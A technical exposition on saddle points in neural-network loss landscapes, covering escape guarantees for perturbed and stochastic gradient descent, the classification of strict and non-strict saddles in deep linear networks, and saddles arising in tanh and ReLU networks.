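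Neither run can then have moved far, because a small drop in loss limits the distance travelled, as it does for gradient flow. If gradient descent lowers the loss by F in t steps, it moves at most √(2ηtF). With the paper's settings, both runs stay within a distance S = √(ε/ρ)/(4ι) of the recorded point, where ι is a logarithmic factor.

Within this distance, the Hessian hardly changes. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the two runs by about 1 + ηγ, and the proof shows that the error from the changing Hessian is never more than half of the main term. The waiting time is ιℓ/√(ρε) steps and the step size is 1/ℓ, so the gap grows by a factor of at least 2^ι, before allowing for that error. If w is larger than 2^(2−ι)S, at least one run ends up further than S from the recorded point. This contradicts the previous paragraph, so at least one of the two runs escapes.

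Therefore, on any line parallel to e, the stuck points all lie within 2^(2−ι)S of one another. Together they form a thin, possibly curved slab across the ball. Jin and colleagues compare it to a narrow band in two dimensions and a thin pancake in three.

If the slab has thickness w and the ball has radius R, a random point lands in the slab with probability at most (w/R)√(d/π). The factor √d appears because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given hyperplane through its center, and the slab may lie along such a hyperplane. However, w more than halves each time ι increases by 1, so a value of ι proportional to log d is enough to offset the √d. The number of parameters therefore enters the bound only through a logarithm.

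The gap grows only if there is negative curvature. If γ is zero, the factor 1 + ηγ equals 1 and the two runs need not separate. Around the saddle of x³ + y², for example, the stuck points fill half the ball.

### A non-strict saddle passes the test

At an exact non-strict saddle, where the gradient and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue are both zero, the two inequalities become

0 ≤ ε and 0 ≥ −√(ρε)

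At a non-strict saddle, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the point is an approximate second-order stationary point for every accuracy ε > 0. Perturbed gradient descent therefore satisfies the theorem's guarantee even if it returns a non-strict saddle.

A smaller ε can rule out a strict saddle, but not a non-strict one. A strict saddle with smallest eigenvalue −γ fails the second inequality once ε is below γ²/ρ. Reducing ε also increases the bound on the number of iterations, whose main factor is ℓρ²(L(θ₀) − L*)/γ⁴ at ε = γ²/ρ. Halving γ makes this factor 16 times larger. With γ = 0.01 and the other quantities equal to 1, it is 10⁸, before the logarithmic factor. As γ tends to zero, the bound tends to infinity.

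Points near a non-strict saddle can also satisfy both inequalities. For x³ + y², the Hessian has Lipschitz constant ρ = 6. On the x-axis, the gradient has norm 3x² and the smaller eigenvalue near the saddle is 6x. With ε = 10⁻⁴, every point from x = −0.0041 to x = 0.0058 satisfies both inequalities. This range includes negative x, where the loss is already lower than at the saddle and gradient descent continues to reduce it. On the valley floor of x²y + y², all points out to about x = 0.046 satisfy them.

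Jin and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that finding second-order stationary points amounts to escaping saddles only if all the saddles are strict, because every exact second-order stationary point is then a local minimum. Under a robust version of this strictness condition, similar to that of Ge and colleagues, they prove that the algorithm ends close to a local minimum.

Some useful problems have only strict saddles. One example is approximating a symmetric matrix M, with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, by the product xxᵀ of a vector with itself. With a suitable scaling of the squared error, the Hessian is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M, where I is the identity matrix. The critical points are zero and ±√λᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the unit eigenvector belonging to λᵢ. The curvature along v₁ is −λ₁ at zero and λᵢ − λ₁ at ±√λᵢvᵢ for i ≥ 2, so it is negative at all of these points. The only other critical points,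 ±√λ₁v₁, are global minima. A second-order guarantee is therefore enough for this problem, but a deep linear network can satisfy the same second-order conditions at a point with high loss.

In 2019, Jin and colleagues listed higher-order saddles as an open problem. A third-order method with a polynomial time bound already existed, but they didn't know whether a simple variant of gradient descent could match it. They expected the overhead to be more than logarithmic. Finding points that satisfy optimality conditions of fourth order or higher is NP-hard.

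### Stochastic gradient descent and newer methods

Training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, whose gradients are already noisy. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, prove that stochastic gradient descent converges to a strict saddle with probability zero from any starting point, even the saddle itself. The proof uses a step size that shrinks like 1/nᵖ, where n is the step number and 0 < p ≤ 1, and the theorem gives no escape time.

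The result covers whole surfaces of saddles, such as a level ridge. The curvature along the ridge is zero, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, which earlier probability-one results for stochastic gradient descent did not allow. But the Hessian must also have a negative eigenvalue at every point on the surface, and these eigenvalues must stay at least a fixed distance below zero.

The noise must have zero mean and bounded size, and it must be "uniformly exciting", which means that at every point and for every unit vector u, the average of the positive part of the noise along u is at least some constant c > 0. The noise can be stronger in some directions than in others, but it cannot vanish in any. Whether minibatch noise in a real network satisfies this condition is a separate question.

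*Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (Chae and Kim, 2026) extends these guarantees to schedule-free gradient descent, a method closer to current practice that needs no planned sequence of step sizes. The method keeps a point that takes the gradient steps and a running average of that point, and it computes each gradient at a mixture of the two. The pair has 2d coordinates, and the pairs that lead to strict saddles have zero volume in that space, much as in the theorem of Lee and colleagues.

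However, a random start is not enough here, because the average and the point coincide after the first step. The possible pairs therefore also form a set of zero volume, which might overlap with the bad set. Chae and Kim solve this by adding a single, arbitrarily small random displacement after the first step. The method then converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. They give no escape time, and the result does not cover non-strict saddles.

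*A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* (Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses of perturbed gradient descent. The method does not converge if the noise continues, and its settings depend on constants such as ℓ and ρ, which users rarely know. Any deterministic method needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to d in the worst case, so removing the randomness is not a solution.

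One trust-region algorithm builds a quadratic model of the loss at each step and approximately minimises it within a ball, called the trust region. The solver for this minimisation starts from a small random vector instead of zero. Near a strict saddle, negative curvature amplifies the random vector until the solver reaches the edge of the region. Near a minimum, the solver removes the random vector's effect, so the method converges. The method reaches a local minimum with high probability, and the number of evaluations grows only logarithmically or a little faster with the dimension d.

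Dragomir and colleagues assume that no Hessian eigenvalue at any critical point lies between −μ and μ, for some fixed positive μ. This is more restrictive than strictness because, besides non-strict saddles, it excludes every flat valley of minima and strict saddles that also have a zero eigenvalue. They think they could relax the assumption, though not easily.

### What the theorems need

- **Smoothness.** The theorems require a Lipschitz gradient, and the time bounds a Lipschitz Hessian as well. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, have kinks in their loss. *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (2022) treats shallow networks of this type separately. Even without kinks, multiplying weights together makes ℓ and ρ grow with the size of the weights, so a proof must also show that the weights stay bounded.
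- **Negative curvature.** Every saddle that the method is to escape must have a negative eigenvalue, and for a useful time bound this eigenvalue cannot be too close to zero.
- **Noise that reaches the descending direction.** A time bound needs random displacements with a component along the eigenvector of negative curvature. Since the algorithm doesn't know this eigenvector, the usual solution is to add noise in all directions.

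## Why do the theorems not cover deep linear networks?

The escape theorems do not cover deep linear networks because their loss has non-strict saddles when they have three or more layers of weights. These networks are simple enough that researchers can locate all of these saddles algebraically.

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. With N layers of weights, and so N − 1 hidden layers, its output and squared loss are

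f(a; θ) = W_N⋯W_2W_1a

L(θ) = ½ × the average over the data of ‖W_N⋯W_2W_1a − b‖²

where θ contains the entries of all the matrices. The product W_N⋯W_1 is a single matrix, so the network can represent only linear functions, and ordinary linear regression finds the best one in a single calculation. Theorists study these networks because training them is much harder than that. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a short proof that the loss is not convex. If all the weights are zero and N is at least 2, changing any one matrix leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero. For a convex function, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, but here the point is one only if the zero function happens to fit the data best.

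### Chains of single weights

The smallest examples have one unit per layer and a single data point, with input 1 and desired output 1. The loss is then

L = ½(w₁w₂⋯w_N − 1)²

and it reaches its minimum, zero, wherever the weights multiply to 1. Let P be the product of all the weights, qᵢ the product without wᵢ, and qᵢⱼ the product without wᵢ and wⱼ. The derivatives are

∂L/∂wᵢ = (P − 1)qᵢ, ∂²L/∂wᵢ² = qᵢ², ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = qᵢqⱼ + (P − 1)qᵢⱼ

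With two weights, q₁₂ is an empty product and equals 1. The Hessian at the origin therefore has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The negative eigenvalue makes the saddle strict, and the loss falls when both weights move away from zero with the same sign.

With three or more weights, every qᵢⱼ contains at least one zero weight at the origin, so the Hessian there is zero. Expanding the square gives L = ½ − P + ½P², so the loss is lower than at the origin wherever P is small and positive, and higher wherever P is negative. The origin is therefore a non-strict saddle. At distance r from it, P is at most (r/√N)^N, so the degree of descent k equals N. Wider networks behave the same way. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (Innocenti, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the Hessian at the origin for layers of any width,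 which has eigenvalues of both signs with one hidden layer and is zero with more.

A chain has other saddles. When P is not 1, the gradient vanishes only if every qᵢ is zero, which requires at least two zero weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) works out the Hessian at these saddles. With exactly two zero weights, wᵢ and wⱼ, its nonzero eigenvalues are qᵢⱼ and −qᵢⱼ, so the saddle is strict. With three or more zero weights, the Hessian is zero and the saddle is non-strict. The degree of descent is the number of zero weights, because the loss falls only when all of them move away from zero.

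For three weights, the saddles are the points on the three coordinate axes, all with loss ½. The Hessian at (0, 0, c) has eigenvalues c, −c and 0, so every saddle except the origin is strict. The strict saddles near the origin are still almost as much of a problem as the origin. Their negative eigenvalue −|c| can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the step bound for perturbed gradient descent grows like 1/c⁴, so no single time bound covers them all.

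### No bad local minima

In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer is a global minimum. Kenji Kawaguchi extended this to any number of layers in 2016 and showed that every other critical point is a saddle. He also showed that all the saddles are strict with one hidden layer, but that deeper networks have non-strict ones, such as the point where all the weights are zero.

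For linear networks with one hidden layer, a method that finds second-order stationary points therefore finds global minima. For deeper linear networks, it may instead return a non-strict saddle with high loss, so the absence of bad local minima does not guarantee that the method finds a global minimum.

Kawaguchi gave only particular examples of non-strict saddles. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz gave the complete list in a 2022 paper that classifies every critical point as a global minimum, a strict saddle or a non-strict saddle.

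### The critical points and their loss

The classification starts from the ordinary least-squares solution. Let C_aa be the average of aaᵀ over the data and C_ba the average of baᵀ. The least-squares matrix is R = C_ba C_aa⁻¹, and its predictions are Ra. Let C be the average of (Ra)(Ra)ᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λ_p and unit eigenvectors u₁, …, u_p, where p is the number of outputs. Each λᵢ is the average squared component of the least-squares predictions along uᵢ.

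Achour and colleagues make the same assumptions about the data as Kawaguchi:

- The network has no more outputs than inputs, and no more inputs than there are training examples.
- C_aa is invertible and C_ba has full rank.
- The eigenvalues of C are all different.

Noisy data with enough examples normally satisfy these conditions. The hidden layers can have any width.

At every critical point, the product of the weight matrices equals the least-squares matrix followed by a projection onto some of the eigenvectors. If S is the set of their indices, then

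W_N⋯W_1 = (sum of uᵢuᵢᵀ over i in S) × R

L = ½ × (average of ‖b‖² − sum of λᵢ over i in S)

The network predicts as well as any linear function could along the eigenvectors indexed by S, and predicts zero along the others. The number of indices in S is the rank r of the product of the weight matrices, which cannot exceed the width m of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output layers. Every set of at most m indices occurs as S at some critical point.

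Suppose a network has two inputs, two outputs and hidden layers of width 2. The inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and the desired output is b = Ma, where M = diag(2, 1). Then R = M, the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1. The loss is half the sum of the squared entries of W_N⋯W_1 − M.

| S | Product of the weights | Loss | Type with three or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
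| empty | 0 | 2.5 | strict and non-strict saddles |
| {2} | diag(0, 1) | 2 | strict saddles only |
| {1} | diag(2, 0) | 0.5 | strict and non-strict saddles |
| {1, 2} | diag(2, 1) | 0 | global minima |

The saddles at loss 2 are all strict because the network has fitted the smaller component instead of the larger one, and its weights can change smoothly to correct this without raising the rank of the product. Let v be the unit vector u₂ turned by an angle φ towards u₁. If the product is vvᵀM, the loss is 2 − 1.5 sin²φ, which falls in proportion to φ² for small φ. The Hessian therefore has a negative eigenvalue.

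Wendin and Altafini point out that this direction is easy to miss. For example, in a three-layer network with all three matrices equal to diag(0, 1), changing only the diagonal entries reveals no negative curvature, because the rotation requires off-diagonal entries. Gradient flow that starts with diagonal matrices keeps them diagonal, so the rotation never occurs, but the set of such starting points has zero volume.

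### What separates strict from non-strict

No rotation lowers the loss at the saddles with loss 0.5. There S contains the r largest eigenvalues, so the product is the best fit that any matrix of rank r can achieve, and a lower loss requires a product of higher rank. Non-strict saddles occur only at the best fit of a lower rank, because at any other saddle, swapping a smaller component for a larger one decreases the loss quadratically.

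Raising the rank means carrying a new component through every layer. If only two layers block that component, small changes to those two are enough to let it through. The decrease in loss is proportional to the product of the two changes, so it is second order and the saddle is strict. If three or more layers block the component, the decrease is proportional to a product of at least three small changes, so it is third order or higher and does not appear in the Hessian.

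Achour and colleagues turn this into an exact condition on ranks. They pick two layers i > j, called a pivot, and look at what remains of the network when these two are left free to change. The remaining matrices form two complementary blocks:

- **Between the two layers:** W_{i−1}⋯W_{j+1}, or the identity matrix if the layers are adjacent.
- **Outside them:** W_{j−1}⋯W_1 C_ab W_N⋯W_{i+1}, where C_ab is the transpose of C_ba and links the last layer back to the first through the data.

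At a critical point, both blocks have rank at least r. The pivot is "tightened" if at least one block has rank exactly r and so has no room for a new component. The critical point is tightened if every pivot is. A saddle is non-strict exactly when it is tightened and S = {1, …, r} with r < m.

A critical point is tightened if three of its weight matrices have rank r. A pivot removes only two layers from the blocks, so at least one of the three remains in a block and limits its rank to r. A network with one hidden layer has two weight matrices and therefore only one pivot, whose blocks are the identity matrix and C_ab. Both have rank at least m, so no critical point with r below m is tightened. This recovers Kawaguchi's result that all saddles of such a network are strict.

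The data from the table provide an example of each kind. In a three-layer network, both of the following choices give the product diag(2, 0) and the loss 0.5:

| | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | diag(2, 0) | diag(1, 0) | diag(1, 0) | non-strict |
| Point B | diag(2, 0) | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 0) | strict |

At point A all three matrices have rank 1, so the point is tightened. At point B, the pivot made of layers 3 and 1 has the blocks W₂ and C_ab, both of rank 2, so the point is not tightened. Let x, y and z be the lower-right entries of W₁, W₂ and W₃. With all other entries fixed, the loss is ½(xyz − 1)², the same as for the chain of three weights. At point A, x = y = z = 0 and this loss decreases only at third order. At point B, x = z = 0 and y = 1, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1, −1 and 0.

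Points A and B compute the same function and have the same loss, so it is impossible to tell from the network's predictions or loss which kind of saddle is nearby. Achour and colleagues prove that, with three or more layers, both kinds exist at the best fit of every rank r from 0 to m − 1. A network with ten outputs and no narrower layer has 1,024 possible sets S, but its non-strict saddles occur at only ten values of the loss.

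They also expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer than strict ones, because the rank condition is hard to satisfy. In a chain of N weights, the strict saddles form surfaces of dimension N − 2 and the non-strict ones surfaces of dimension N − 3. But this rarity doesn't help much, because strict saddles close to a non-strict one have almost no negative curvature.

### A high loss that passes the test

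The gap in the theorems appears well before the parameters reach an exact saddle. For example, if four weights in a chain each equal 0.1, their product is 0.0001, so the loss is ½ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.4999, compared with 0.5 at the origin and 0 at the minimum.

Each component of the gradient is −0.9999 × 0.1³, or about −0.001, so the gradient norm is 0.0019998, just under 0.002. The Hessian's diagonal entries are 0.000001 and its off-diagonal entries are about −0.01. Its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.000001 − 3 × 0.01, or −0.03, in the direction where all four weights increase equally.

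Within distance 0.5 of the origin, ρ = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the Hessian of this loss. With ε = 0.002, an approximate second-order stationary point may have a gradient norm up to 0.002 and a smallest Hessian eigenvalue down to −√(ρε), or about −0.045. The point meets both conditions even though its loss is 99.98 per cent of the loss at the origin, so an algorithm that returned it would satisfy the theorem's guarantee.

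The next table repeats the calculation for other depths, again with every weight equal to 0.1, ε = 0.002 and ρ = 1.

| Weights in the chain | Loss | Gradient norm | Smallest eigenvalue | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.14 | −0.97 | no |
| 3 | 0.499 | 0.017 | −0.20 | no |
| 4 | 0.4999 | 0.0020 | −0.030 | yes |
| 6 | 0.499999 | 0.000024 | −0.0005 | yes |

Lowering ε shrinks the region that passes but never removes it. When all four weights equal w, the gradient norm is about 2w³ and the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is about −3w². Even if ε is a thousand times smaller, at 0.000002, the point where all four weights equal 0.01 still passes.

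Gradient descent can still leave a point that passes the test. From four weights of 0.1, gradient flow reaches weights of 0.9 after a time of about 50. Cohen and Razin's analysis of the product explains the slow start. They assume that the layers are balanced, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for each pair of neighbours. In a chain, this means that the weights have equal size. With N balanced layers, a component of size σ in the product moves Nσ^(2−2/N) times as fast as it would if gradient flow acted on the product directly. For N = 4 and σ = 0.0001, this factor is 0.000004. The factor is zero for a component that is missing from the product, so gradient flow cannot move a balanced network away from the best fit of rank r.

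### What is proved about convergence

The theorems on gradient flow come closest to an answer. Wendin and Altafini show that the path of gradient flow stays bounded and, because the loss is a polynomial, always converges to a single critical point. This leaves open which critical point it reaches.

With one hidden layer, gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every start, because all the saddles are strict. For deeper networks, Bubacarr Bah and colleagues proved that gradient flow from almost every start converges to the best fit among matrices of some rank r. As Achour and colleagues explain, this rules out convergence only to strict saddles. If r equals m, the largest rank the network allows, the limit is a global minimum, but for any smaller r, the limit could be a non-strict saddle under the theorem.

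Under gradient flow, a conservation law rules out convergence to some of these saddles for almost every starting point. The matrix W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers. Taking the trace shows that the difference between the sums of squared entries of any two layers also stays constant. If two weight matrices both shrink to zero, this difference must have been zero at the start, which has probability zero for a random start. So gradient flow almost never converges to a saddle with two or more zero weight matrices, including the origin.

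For a chain of any depth, gradient flow from a random start therefore converges to a global minimum with probability one, because every saddle of a chain has at least two zero weights. From (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) it converges to the origin, but only because the four weights have exactly the same absolute value. If the first weight is −0.09 instead, it rises through zero while the other three are still at 0.044, and from then on all four grow. The magnitudes of small random weights always differ little in absolute terms, so gradient flow can still pass near the origin and spend a long time there. Ohad Shamir proved that gradient descent on such chains can take time exponential in the depth from standard random starts.

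Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg reach the same conclusion about the origin of the three-weight chain without using a conservation law. They study the direction of the path, as for the monkey saddle. Their theorem requires the lowest-order part of the loss to have isolated critical points on the unit sphere, and −xyz meets this requirement. In wider networks, these critical points generally come in continuous families, because rotating the units of a hidden layer leaves the product of the weight matrices unchanged. They conjecture that the theorem holds even when the critical points are not isolated.

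Neither argument covers point A, where no matrix is zero. Achour and colleagues leave open whether the set of starting points that converge to such saddles can have positive volume, though others have conjectured that gradient flow almost always finds a global minimum.

Stronger guarantees exist for some starting points. The simplest follows from the fact that gradient flow never raises the loss. In the example with M = diag(2, 1), the lowest saddles have loss 0.5, so any start with a loss below 0.5 leads to a global minimum. Starting with unequal layers also helps. In a chain, the loss obeys dL/dt = −2(q₁² + … + q_N²)L. Suppose one weight starts smaller in size than all the others. The square of each other weight then exceeds the square of the smallest by an amount that stays constant under gradient flow. If K is the product of these amounts, L falls at least as fast as e^(−2Kt). Convergence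 is fast from (0, 1, 1), where K is 1, but from (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) K is 0.0009 and the guaranteed rate is about a thousand times slower. Wendin and Altafini prove a version for matrices, provided that the layer widths rise to a maximum and then fall, and that the conserved differences have enough eigenvalues of the right sign.

In very wide networks, gradient descent avoids non-strict saddles for another reason. Simon Du and Wei Hu proved that gradient descent from a standard random start reaches a global minimum in polynomial time, with high probability, if the hidden layers are wide enough. The required width grows at least in proportion to the number of layers and also depends on the data. In their proof, the product W_N⋯W_2 keeps full rank at every step. Achour and colleagues observe that the pivot made of the last and first layers then cannot be tightened at a saddle with r below m, so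 gradient descent meets no non-strict saddle, although such saddles still exist in the wide network.

The guarantee is weaker for stochastic gradient descent. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a regularised squared loss, the parameters stay bounded and converge to the set of critical points with probability one. The proof does not require a Lipschitz gradient, which the loss of a deep linear network lacks. But the critical points include saddles as well as minima, and regularisation can add a bad minimum. The usual penalty on squared weights turns the non-strict saddle at the origin of a network with three or more layers into a local minimum, as it does for x³ + y².

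## Which nonlinear networks have non-strict saddles?

Fully connected networks with three or more layers of weights generally have non-strict saddles where all weights are zero. Networks with a single hidden layer can have them too, for example where one neuron duplicates another. There is no complete list like the one for deep linear networks, so the evidence consists of particular saddles and a few small classes of network.

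### All weights zero

A fully connected network applies a nonlinear activation function σ to every component after each layer except the last:

f(a; θ) = W_Nσ(W_{N−1}σ(⋯σ(W_1a)))

Suppose σ is smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero. The functions tanh, GELU and SiLU all fit this description. Suppose also that the network has one output and no bias terms. With ⟨ ⟩ for the average over the data, the squared loss is

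L = ½⟨b²⟩ − ⟨bf⟩ + ½⟨f²⟩

Near zero, σ(u) is about σ′(0)u, so f is about σ′(0)^(N−1) W_N⋯W_1a, the output of a deep linear network. At distance r from the origin, f is therefore at most of order r^N, and so is any drop in the loss. With three or more layers, the Hessian at the origin is zero. If the desired output is also correlated with the input (⟨ba⟩ ≠ 0), the loss does fall at order r^N, and the origin is a non-strict saddle with degree of descent N. Rawal and DeWeese assume the same correlation in studying escape from this saddle.

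Without that correlation the saddle is flatter, and even a network with one hidden layer can have a non-strict saddle at the origin. Take a single tanh neuron, f = v tanh(wa), with a standard Gaussian input a and desired output b = a³ − 3a. Here ⟨ba⟩ = 0, and near the origin the loss changes by

2vw³ + ½v²w² + terms of sixth order and higher.

Along v = −2w this equals −2w⁴, so the degree of descent is 4. But in a linear network with one hidden layer, every saddle is strict.

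Networks with bias terms also have non-strict saddles. Suppose all the weight matrices are zero, the output bias equals the average desired output, and the hidden biases have any values. The network then outputs the same constant for every input, and no other constant fits better. All N weight matrices must become nonzero before the output can depend on the input, so the loss can fall only at order N. The Hessian has one positive eigenvalue, which corresponds to shifting the constant, and its other eigenvalues are zero. Adding biases therefore replaces a single non-strict saddle with a family of them, one for each choice of hidden biases. The argument doesn't require σ(0) = 0, so it also applies to activations such as the logistic sigmoid.

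Whether gradient flow can converge to the origin is harder to settle for nonlinear networks than for linear ones. In a linear network, the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers stays constant, so almost no starting point leads to the origin. Rawal and DeWeese show that with a smooth activation this difference changes at a rate that depends on uσ′(u) − σ(u), which is about −2u³/3 for tanh when u is small, so the difference is only approximately constant near the origin. For a chain of three weights with tanh between them, almost no starting point leads to the origin. This follows from the result of Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, which still applies because it depends only on the lowest-order part of the loss, and that part is the same as for the linear chain up to a constant.

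### Duplicated and silent neurons

In 2000 Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed that a solution of a small network reappears in a larger one as a continuous set of critical points. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v can be split into two neurons that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights sv and (1 − s)v. The network's output is the same for every s, including negative values and values above 1.

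If the small network was at a critical point, so is the larger one. The gradient for each copy's outgoing weight equals the original neuron's, which was zero. The gradient for each copy's incoming weights is the original's multiplied by s or 1 − s, so it is also zero. Varying s traces a straight line of critical points with the same loss. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) works out which of these points are minima and which are saddles when the activation is smooth.

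The answer depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Give them incoming weights w + (1 − s)δ and w − sδ. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and to second order the loss changes by

½s(1 − s) δᵀQδ, where Q = v⟨eσ″(w·a)aaᵀ⟩

and e is the error f − b. Ding and colleagues use the name "inner Hessian" for the matrix that governs such changes. In suitable coordinates, the Hessian of the larger network consists of the small network's Hessian, the block s(1 − s)Q, and a zero for movement along the line.

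Suppose the small network was at a minimum with only positive eigenvalues, and v is not zero. The possibilities are then:

| Value of s | Q has only positive eigenvalues | Q has only negative eigenvalues | Q has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | minimum | strict saddle | strict saddle |
| exactly 0 or 1 | non-strict saddle | non-strict saddle | non-strict saddle |
| below 0 or above 1 | strict saddle | minimum | strict saddle |

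At s = 0, the first copy's outgoing weight is zero. The factor s(1 − s) is also zero, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. But s can change, and for small s the loss changes by about ½s δᵀQδ. This change is negative when s and δᵀQδ have opposite signs, so the loss can fall at third order.

The simplest function of this kind is ½sδ², where s and δ are scalars. Every point with δ = 0 is critical. Those with positive s are minima, those with negative s are strict saddles, and the origin is a non-strict saddle. Gradient flow keeps s² − δ²/2 constant. If s starts above |δ|/√2, which is true of about 30 per cent of directions from the origin, the flow converges to one of the minima. If s starts equal to |δ|/√2, the flow converges to the origin, and if s starts lower, the loss keeps falling. The main danger near this non-strict saddle is therefore convergence to the neighbouring minima, which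 have the same loss as the saddle.

With several outputs, the whole line usually consists of strict saddles. Moving the copies apart while shifting outgoing weight from one to the other changes each output j, and the correlation between that change and the output's error depends on Gⱼ = ⟨eⱼσ′(w·a)a⟩. At a critical point of the small network, the sum of the vⱼGⱼ must be zero, but the individual Gⱼ need not be. If any Gⱼ is nonzero, the Hessian has a nonzero off-diagonal entry in the same row as a zero diagonal entry, so it has a negative eigenvalue, even at s = 0.

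Ding and colleagues prove that saddles of the small network stay saddles for every value of s and any number of copies. Berfin Şimşek and colleagues showed in 2021 that a strict saddle also stays strict, since its negative eigenvalue reappears in the larger Hessian. A non-strict saddle of the small network can become strict, however, if s(1 − s)Q has a negative eigenvalue, because adding neurons then creates a direction of negative curvature that the small network lacked.

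An extra neuron can also contribute nothing to the output because all its weights are zero, provided σ(0) = 0. If its weights change to small values w′ and v′, the loss changes by about v′σ′(0)⟨ea⟩·w′. This change is second order in the weights, so the point is a strict saddle whenever the remaining error is correlated with the input (⟨ea⟩ ≠ 0).

The same constructions work in deeper networks. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for general loss functions, the landscape of a deep network contains every critical point of every narrower network of the same depth, and extends the result to the channels of convolutional networks. A longer paper, *Embedding Principle* (2021), distinguishes embeddings that split neurons from those that add only silent ones. The embedded critical points have many zero eigenvalues but can still be strict. For example,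 the strict saddle with 31 negative eigenvalues in *Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches* comes from a minimum of a 30-parameter network whose neurons were split until it had 100 parameters.

*Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* relies on a lemma that if all the zero eigenvalues belong to directions along a smooth surface of critical points, the loss is purely quadratic across the surface in suitable coordinates. Any saddle on such a surface is therefore strict. A non-strict saddle must have additional zero eigenvalues, as happens on the line of duplicated neurons at s = 0 and s = 1.

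Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, trained a network with two tanh neurons on 100 points from the function 2 tanh(x), with and without noise in the target outputs. During two million training steps, the parameters first approached a region where the network reduces to a smaller one, which produced a plateau. They then left it and reached a better fit. Maleknia and Sato counted two unstable directions on the plateau, which suggests a strict saddle. They also note that two neurons with exactly equal weights receive equal gradients and never separate, but a random start has probability zero of producing such a pair.

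### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

ReLU networks need a different test because their loss can have a kink wherever a neuron's incoming weights w are perpendicular to a training input, and the Hessian may not exist there. Training reaches these points, so a complete theory must include them.

*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) defines a point as stationary if the loss has no negative slope in any direction leading away from it. By this definition, |x| has a stationary point at zero and −|x| does not, which matches how gradient descent behaves on the two functions. The paper covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases, trained on a finite dataset. The activation can have any two different slopes, one on each side of zero.

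Their classification depends on "escape neurons". In a network with one output, an escape neuron has zero outgoing weight, but turning its incoming weights slightly would make its activity correlated with the error. If the incoming weights turn by t and the outgoing weight becomes h, the loss changes by about htg, where g is the correlation gained per unit of turning. This change is negative for the right sign of h. Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum, and that with one output the converse also holds. Since htg is second order, the loss near every saddle of a one-output network falls like the square of the distance, so these saddles have degree of descent 2, like strict saddles, even where no Hessian exists.

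In networks with several outputs, a stationary point without escape neurons is still a local minimum, but some local minima may also have escape neurons. Wu and colleagues argue that such minima are rare.

An experiment illustrates the theorem with a network of 50 ReLU neurons trained on five data points, starting from weights of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The loss had three plateaus. The network left the first after about 42,000 steps and the second after about 152,000, each time because a group of tiny neurons grew. On the third plateau, the only tiny neurons left were dead ones, which output zero on all the data and receive no gradient. This plateau is a local minimum by the theorem, and small random changes to the parameters never lowered the loss.

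Duplicated neurons also behave differently in ReLU networks. Away from its kink, ReLU has zero second derivative, so the matrix Q vanishes and separating two copies of a neuron creates no new descent direction. At a kink, a duplicate with a negative share of the outgoing weight may not even be stationary. Wu and colleagues show that in networks trained from extremely small initial weights, every escape from a saddle involves the growth of tiny neurons.

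The finite training set matters for this result. In *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, Patrick Cheridito, Arnulf Jentzen and Florian Rossmannek instead define the loss as an integral over an interval of inputs. Their network has one input and N ReLU neurons with biases, and the target function is a straight line with nonzero slope. They prove that for almost every step size and almost every starting point, gradient descent does not converge to any saddle in a large class.

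The usual proof fails because some neurons become active exactly at the end of the interval, and the loss has no Hessian there. Cheridito and colleagues replace the gradient of these neurons with a smooth version that agrees with the true gradient along any run that converges to the saddle. They then show that the derivative of the modified gradient has a negative eigenvalue. Their version of the manifold theorem also doesn't require a Lipschitz gradient, which ReLU networks lack.

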